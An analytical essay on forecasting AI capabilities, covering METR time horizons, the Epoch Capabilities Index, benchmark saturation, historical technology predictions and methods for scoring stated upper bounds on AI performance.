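METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index now each combine many tasks into one trend. METR's suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR times skilled people and takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that for 29% of the tasks, METR instead uses an expert's estimate of the time. Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

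METR fits a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 4 hours and *β* = 1, for instance, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

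Even a precise time horizon doesn't show which tasks a model can do, because a 50% success rate can combine tasks it always completes with tasks it always fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The series has risen quickly. The first four estimates below come from January 2026, before METR corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter.

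| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They expected AI to automate many month-long tasks within five years if the results carried over to real software work. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but the doubling times for more recent periods became shorter.

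| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

These differences can move a forecast by more than two years. Going from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. AI would get there in early 2030 if each doubling took 197 days, in late 2028 at 131 days, and in late 2027 at 89 days. Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, not from the models. The new task suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

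The required success rate affects the level of the trend much more than its slope. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses METR's 2025 data and gives a doubling time of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon. At that pace, models would reach 80% reliability on a task about 14 months after earlier models reached 50%.

Equal increases in time horizon can also involve very different increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

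### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models on one scale even if they took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assume that

score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *α* depends on how varied the benchmark's questions are. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and had a computer find the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that fitted them best. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests together.

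The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it could have produced any pattern over time. Among the leading models, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. *Frontier Lag* notes that the published index stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On that scale, 0.55 units is roughly 13 to 16 points. In September 2026, Epoch reported a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

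To make the units easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's horizons and found that the two were closely related. A rise of 0.55 units corresponds to a horizon about 7.6 times as long, which implies a doubling roughly every four months. This is close to METR's rate since 2023, but the uncertainty grows quickly. Their extrapolation to October 2028 gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

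### What happens when a test runs out of hard tasks

Both methods need tasks that the best models fail. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours and only 31 that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By February 2026, METR considered the suite nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it (METR, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) attributes Claude Opus 4.6's very wide interval to this near-saturation, since the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few were left for finding the limit of its ability.

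When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, small choices in the analysis can change the estimate a great deal. METR (2026) found that leaving out the tasks with public solutions would cut Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from about 12 hours to 7. The estimate would also have fallen, to 9 hours, if the model had done better and succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

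Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, and the highest of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was at least 24 times the lowest. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities kept improving exponentially but that models did worse when a task called for judgement. For example, when models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

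FrontierMath Tier 4 stopped being hard for the best models even sooner. When Epoch AI launched this set of 50 research-level mathematics problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set.

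The two scores are not directly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been only about 9% on the rest. Ho and colleagues had warned in 2025 that their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Nearly every model scored close to zero on them, and the curve is flat there, so a large gain in capability barely changes the score.

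The curve is just as flat at the top. In the formula for the index, a score of 98% means that *α*(*C* − *D*) is about 4, and doubling that to 8 raises the score to only 99.97%. With 43 problems, nobody could measure the difference. A nearly perfect score therefore sets a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound, which is why the most capable models look hardest to bound.

### Changes of method and hidden ceilings

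A new way of building AI can change the slope of a trend. When Ho and colleagues extrapolated from the data available in September 2024, they slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The likely cause was reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In the full data, the rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024.

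People can detect such a break only after it happens. In simulations with a moderate amount of noise, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months when all models sped up, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. If AI began to speed up AI research considerably, forecasters would probably spend months unsure whether the old trend still held. Such a speedup may already be happening, since Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

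Long forecasts are very sensitive to the assumed slope of the trend. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) gives the example of a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Changing this parameter can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating the parameter.

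A steady exponential trend also gives almost no information about a ceiling, so it can neither provide an upper bound on capability nor show that capability will grow without limit. Suppose horizons follow an S-shaped curve that levels off at *K* hours, with growth at a horizon of *h* hours equal to the original rate multiplied by 1 − *h*/*K*. At a horizon of 12 hours, a ceiling of 1,200 hours would have slowed growth by only 1%, and a ceiling of 1.2 million hours by 0.001%. METR's estimates are far too uncertain to distinguish these cases, and METR makes a similar point when it explains why it doesn't fit an S-shaped curve.

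### Moving from test tasks to real work

A trend may also not hold for other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that even the software tasks are unrealistic, because a program can score all of them and none involves working or competing with others. He also considers METR's sample of people too small and too biased to establish how long the tasks take humans.

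Data from AI companies support part of this criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. By comparison, if *β* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 84% of three-hour tasks. The rate also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

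Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data, that real-world horizons are much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, and that the gap is growing. The first claim looks right. But if we put OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks into METR's formula, again with *β* = 1, the 50% horizon rises from about 0.9 hours in March to 2.6 in October, doubling about every four and a half months, which is not slow. Naam bases the second claim on the 80% horizon from June to October, a shorter period and a stricter standard. Horizons on real work may therefore be much shorter than on the tests without growing much more slowly, though seven months of data from one company is too little to be sure.

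### Inventions that nobody has listed

These methods cover only tasks that someone has written down, which is their most serious limit. To add a task to its suite, METR needs people who can finish it or an expert who can estimate how long it would take. METR could not have added the task of refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because no person had ever refuted it and an expert who believed it was true would have called the task impossible. People also can't describe or score a task for an invention they haven't thought of.

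Success at listed tasks is also a poor guide to how many open problems a model will solve. Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems, which have known answers, but very few of the open Erdős problems that Epoch gave it. A forecaster could not have predicted the Erdős result from Tier 4 scores alone.

Mowshowitz also argues that AI will gain abilities people were not considering, so anyone who expects it to do only a listed set of things starts from a bad premise. He was writing as American security agencies and several technology companies urged a rapid move to new kinds of encryption, following recent advances in cryptography. He had not yet examined the advances in detail, but encryption is a good example of the difficulty. Nobody could tell from a steady rise in software scores when someone will find a weakness in a particular cipher, or whether the cipher has one.

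### The case that trends still bound inventions

Defenders of trends can accept all this and still argue that an unlisted invention requires ordinary abilities. The ECI's single number for each model predicts scores on very different tests fairly well. This suggests that many abilities rise together, so a model that is mediocre at everything people have measured is unlikely to excel at something they haven't. METR used similar reasoning when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research.

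Progress at the frontier has also come in fairly small steps, with smaller and more frequent jumps than in GPT-4's time. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. If this pattern continues, a model far beyond all others should be rare, and people who watch the trend would usually have some warning.

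The argument becomes more quantitative for long projects. Suppose an invention needs 50 stages of four hours each, and a model has a four-hour horizon, meaning it succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. If every stage depends on the one before and the model can't detect its own mistakes, its chance of completing the project is 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. A forecaster can calculate this without knowing what the invention is.

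The weak point is the assumption that mistakes go unnoticed. If the model can check each stage and try it up to ten times, its chance at each stage rises to 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, and its chance of finishing all 50 rises to about 95%. These figures are too high, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the 60% expected if attempts were independent. But the calculation still shows how quickly a reliable checker, which AI systems now have in mathematics, can remove the bound.

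A small gain on an index can also accompany a large gain on a particular task, just as a rise in per-step accuracy from 0.95 to 0.99 more than doubles the success rate on a 20-step task. And some inventions may depend on one short idea that people missed, so finding them would not require a long project. Trends are therefore more reassuring about AI inventing a new drug, which needs many stages of work that take months to check, than about AI finding a new flaw in widely used software, which a program can test within seconds.

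## How well forecasters have predicted technology and AI

Nobody can extrapolate a trend for an invention that isn't on any list, so arguments about such inventions depend on what experts find plausible. Amodei's estimate that AI could fit a century of progress in biology into ten years is one such judgement, and a tester's confidence that a list of possible harms is complete is another. Experts have dismissed some inventions shortly before someone made them, and have promised others that nobody has delivered.

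### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's chain reaction

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, opened a discussion of atomic transmutation at a scientific meeting in Leicester (*Atomic Transmutation*, 1933). He dismissed the hope of getting energy by splitting atoms as "moonshine", according to a cable in the Otago Daily Times article *Splitting of the Atom* (1933). Other newspapers worded the remark differently but also used "moonshine".

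Rutherford had evidence for this. The year before, physicists at his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. At 250,000 volts, only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but accelerating the billion protons needed for it took 2.5 × 10¹⁴ electronvolts, about 15 million times as much.

The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled thinking about Rutherford's remark as he walked through London that autumn. Neutrons, discovered in 1932, have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. Szilard realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons could double at each step. Eighty-one doublings would be enough to split nearly every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 without knowing which element would work. Chemists in Berlin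 found in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and a team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining chain reaction four years later.

Rutherford's limit was about right for the reactions physicists could produce at the time. It failed when they found a new reaction, just as a limit on how hard someone can hit with a hand-held rock fails once the rock has a handle.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the writer Arthur C. Clarke distinguished two mistakes behind false claims of impossibility. In a failure of nerve, experts have all the facts they need but don't accept what those facts imply. In a failure of imagination, they reason well from the known facts but don't allow for a vital fact that nobody has discovered yet. Clarke used Rutherford's mistake as an example of a failure of imagination.

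A mistaken claim that a technology is impossible can look like a proof from physics. In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton argued that no rocket could reach the Moon. A gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth, and a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew, releases less than 1,500. Both figures are correct, but most of the fuel doesn't have to escape, because a rocket burns it on the way up and leaves it behind. The escape speed is 11.2 kilometres a second. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres a second, the rocket equation gives a starting mass of *e*^(11.2/3), or about 42 kilograms, for each kilogram that reaches escape speed, ignoring air resistance and gravity during the burn. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published this equation in 1903.

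Anyone who checked Bickerton's argument could have found the mistake, whereas checking Rutherford's arithmetic would not have revealed nuclear fission. An upper bound that survives expert review therefore probably contains no mistake that checking can find, but a phenomenon no one has discovered yet could still make it wrong.

### Electricity too cheap to meter

Once physicists had accepted nuclear power, some officials promised too much from it. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that the next generation would enjoy electricity too cheap to meter. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the cost of American nuclear electricity instead doubled or tripled, and that for several decades forecasts of it were too low by a factor of about three. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to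 control energy from nuclear fusion within two decades, but there is still no commercial fusion power.

AI has a similar history. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Hand-picked examples can make experts look either too cautious or too bold. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complains that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is feasible cite successful or failed forecasts chosen to fit the writer's view. Measuring how often forecasters are right requires collecting forecasts without first looking at how they turned out.

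### Weapons of 2020, as forecast in the 1990s

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020, taken from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, from 0 (wrong) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if any country had a tested and qualified system, if someone sold it, or if some army used it, even experimentally.

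The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication scored much higher (0.87) than those about weapons, armour and vehicles (0.65). Kott and Perconti cite an older review by Richard Albright with a similar result. Among forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, about 80% of those about computing and communication were correct, compared with less than half of those about other fields. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily.

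Another review, by Shannon Fye and colleagues, found a far lower success rate, with only 14% of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeding, compared with 38% or 39% for shorter periods. Part of the difference between this review and Kott and Perconti's comes from the scoring. Fye's team required an event to happen close to the predicted year, within 30% of the forecast's length, so an event predicted for 20 years ahead had to happen between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if what it predicted existed by the deadline, however early it came. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible if research succeeds" into "will be available".

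Some of the 81 forecasts were upper bounds, such as one source's prediction that no ground vehicle or aircraft would carry a laser weapon by 2020. Two other sources predicted lasers that could destroy aircraft. Both forecasts were in the category of weapons fired at visible targets, which had the lowest average score, 0.50.

The most serious gap for setting upper bounds is that Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that arrived without being forecast. They call this a profound limitation, since an army that fails to foresee a weapon may suffer as badly as one that prepares for the wrong weapon. The score of 0.76 covers only technologies that forecasters named. It would be the same whether forecasters had missed five others or five hundred, so it can't be used to estimate how often they miss a technology, as Rutherford did.

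Muehlhauser reviewed this literature for a philanthropic funder that makes long-range forecasts about its own grants, and concluded that the literature is hard to learn much from. Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how accurate they had to be. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each one, but very overconfident if they were 90% sure. And without a simple method to compare against, you can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or easy questions.

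### Testing cost forecasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond avoided most of these problems by testing a formula instead of people. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, such as transistors, solar panels, plastics and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each year in the records, they forecast later costs from the previous five yearly changes, using no later data. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

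Their model treats the logarithm of the cost, *y*, as a random walk with a steady drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ,

where *μ* is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is that year's random shock. The forecast extends the drift, so it goes wrong for two reasons. Shocks add up over time, and the estimate of *μ* is imperfect. With *m* past changes to learn from, the average squared error *τ* years ahead should grow roughly in proportion to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*. If *m* is 5, the typical error after 20 years is about nine times the error after one. The real errors grew at about this rate, although they were larger than the simplest version implied, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another.

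Farmer and Lafond's method gives a range as well as a forecast. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year, which gives a middle forecast of about 15 cents for 2030. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their distribution is symmetric on a log scale, and $0.82 is about 5.5 times the middle forecast, so it also implies a 5% chance of a price below about 3 cents. That 3-cent price is a kind of upper bound on progress, with a 5% chance of being wrong.

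The test is biased, though, because the researchers used the full records to keep the 53 technologies that had improved and drop the other 13, including nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave out nuclear electricity. The method also needs several years of prices, so it can estimate how cheap solar panels will become but not whether somebody will invent a different source of power.

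### Ninety-five predictions about AI

Predictions of human-level AI are closer to predictions of an unknown invention, because nobody knew what such a machine would look like. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 statements about AI's future made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of any range. The dates were often fifty years apart. Only 12 of 55 predictors chose a date within five years of the end of their own expected lifespan, so the data did not support the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death.

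The paper became known for another claim, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, but this was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so the same person could appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* includes Armstrong's new breakdown. Among people working on general AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 47% among futurists. The groups differ in this breakdown, though the samples are small.

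There are still reasons to distrust predicted dates for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge best when they soon learn whether they were right, and people who predict human-level AI decades ahead get almost no feedback. AI Impacts adds that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and to have their predictions published, which biases published predictions towards early dates. It considers AI predictions less reliable than many other kinds of prediction, though possibly still quite informative.

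Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that takes a lot of work of a known kind, which they call grind, from progress that takes insight. People can estimate grind fairly well, as managers do when they schedule a video game's development. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for so long as to suggest that it probably wouldn't be solved soon. Fourteen years later, a mathematician and Anthropic's Claude had a proof that the Lean proof checker accepted.

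### Forecasts of AI since 2021

Since 2021, forecasters have made many short-range predictions about AI with numbers and deadlines, so we can score them. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created the MATH benchmark of competition problems, offered prizes for forecasting the best scores on four benchmarks. The best MATH score was then 6.9%. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected it to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that it reached 50.3%, in a result published on the day of the deadline.

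The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, where they expected 57% and the result was about 68%. But they somewhat overestimated progress on a test of whether image recognition can withstand deliberate interference.

Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain part of the failure on MMLU but explains much less of the failure on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that even without the limit, the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile, meaning he would have given a score that high or higher less than a 5% chance. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety to forecast MATH scores for 2026 without such limits. The actual 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

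Some forecasters then improved. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the predictions he had published for June 2023. The actual results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, which is about what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect. The crowd on Metaculus did equally well, but Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

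Panels run by the Forecasting Research Institute also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters initially gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. The best score had reached 69.6% by June 2023. Many of them had apparently not yet heard of the 50.3% result when they answered, and they raised their estimates later in the tournament. According to the institute's later review, superforecasters in the same tournament gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

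The forecasts for 2025 as a whole were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly.

| Measure | Starting point | Middle forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
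| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Among the underestimates, revenue had the largest relative error. The starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI thinks this explains only part of the error, because many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold.

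The survey included enough information to work out that the highest possible score on RE-Bench was about 1.82. Some respondents still forecast higher scores, probably because they had not considered the maximum.

AI progress has so far been slower than in *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of fast progress. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over most AI research within about two years. When its authors graded it in early 2026, they found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, although most of its other predictions for 2025 were on schedule. A scenario is not necessarily its authors' central forecast, and Lifland, one of the authors, had a median date of around 2031 for human-level AI.

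Between 2025 and 2026, the expected date on Metaculus for "weakly general" AI moved later, even as AI systems began to solve famous open problems. The question requires a single system to pass four specific tests, including a conversation test based on a contest that has since ended and a test of learning the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The date can therefore move later because nobody runs the tests, even while AI improves.

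These errors go in both directions, so we can't correct expert opinion by moving every date earlier or every score higher. But the large errors on MATH, the Olympiad and revenue were all underestimates by people with good track records or strong expectations of progress. An upper bound based on what such people find implausible should allow for errors that large.

### What forecasters can do about an invention nobody has named

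Popper argued that nobody can know the content of a future discovery, but base rates can still be used to predict how often discoveries come. If a problem has been open for *T* years, and today is a random point in the time it stays open, the chance that someone solves it within the next *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). In 2012 the Riemann hypothesis was 153 years old, so this rule gave it a 14/167, or 8%, chance of being solved by 2026. The rule assumes that research continues at its old pace. If AI made mathematicians ten times as productive for the whole period, those 14 years would count as 140, and the chance would be about 48%. Base rates are therefore least reliable when a new kind of inventor, such as AI, contributes to the research.

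Expert surveys have a different weakness, because experts can rate only the possibilities they are given. Surveys can get around this by asking about effects instead of methods, such as whether anyone will find a way to make a particular vaccine useless by 2030. When even the effect is hard to define, Muehlhauser mentions that forecasters can write down a vague prediction and estimate how likely a named person is to judge it true at a later date. For example, they could estimate how likely a panel in 2031 is to say that AI has produced a weapon that was on no published list in 2026. Forecasts about unnamed inventions can then be scored, though Muehlhauser warns that this method is often too expensive.

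Scenarios are a poor way to estimate probabilities, because each added detail makes the whole story less likely. They are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. A government that works through an imagined attack on its power grid may discover that nobody is responsible for restarting the grid, and fixing that would also help with attacks it hadn't imagined.

Engineers can sometimes show that physics permits a technology long before anyone can build it. In 1945 Clarke worked out that three satellites, each orbiting once a day above the equator, could relay radio signals to almost the entire world. An uncrewed communications satellite reached such an orbit in 1964, though Clarke had expected large stations with crews living on board. This kind of analysis usually proves that something is possible, which sets a lower bound on what a future inventor could do. It sets an upper bound only if the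 limit applies to every design, and it is easy to mistake a limit on one design for a limit on all of them, as Bickerton did.

Forecasters can also set aside some probability for "something else". Steinhardt listed improvements that might raise the MATH score, such as larger models and better prompts. When he checked a year later, most of them had happened, but he had forgotten that future models would also train on more data. He took this as a reminder to consider an "other" category.

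Past experience can be used to estimate the size of that category. Suppose experts listed the likely methods for each of 20 hard problems before anyone solved them, and five of the solutions used a method that was not on the list. A standard estimate of the chance that the next solution will also use an unlisted method is (5 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 27%. This estimate doesn't measure how much damage a surprise would do, and few people have kept the lists needed to calculate it.

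### Stating an upper bound so that someone can score it

A forecaster who can't prove an upper bound can still state one as a high percentile, such as "I am 95% confident that no AI will score above *U* on this test by 30 June." The superforecasters' first estimate for MATH was a bound of this kind, with *U* = 55%.

To prevent forecasters from choosing a uselessly high *U*, whoever scores the bound can use a rule called quantile loss. Let *q* be the stated confidence and *x* the result. The penalty is

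(1 − *q*)(*U* − *x*) if *x* is at or below *U*, and *q*(*x* − *U*) if *x* is above it.

Raising *U* slightly increases the penalty by 1 − *q* per point when the result falls below *U* and reduces it by *q* per point when the result falls above. The expected penalty is lowest when these two effects balance, which happens when the chance of a result below *U* is exactly *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting the bound they really believe.

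For instance, suppose three forecasters had each given a 95% upper bound for the MATH result in June 2022, which was 50.3%. A bound of 20% would get a penalty of 28.8, a bound of 60% would get 0.5, and a bound of 100% would get 2.5. The rule penalizes an overconfident bound most, but it also penalizes a bound that excludes nothing.

An upper bound on AI performance has to specify the date and which tools are allowed. The rules for the MATH forecasts excluded calculators and code. Shortly after the 2023 deadline, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run programs, compared with the official result of 69.6%. A bound of 75% would have held under the forecast rules, but would have failed within weeks if code had been allowed.

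Only a series of results can show whether someone's 95% bounds deserve trust. If each bound has a 95% chance of holding and the results are independent, three or more out of ten should fail only about 1% of the time. Steinhardt thinks most beginners set their 95% ranges too narrow, and he attributes his own better results partly to practice.

A good record with 95% bounds is still far from enough for a safety case. Clymer and colleagues suggested limits such as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If none of a forecaster's *n* past bounds has failed, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, so supporting a 0.1% limit would take about 3,000 bounds without a failure. The bounds would also have to fail independently, but bounds on AI often don't, because a single new training method can raise scores on many tests in the same month and break dozens of bounds.
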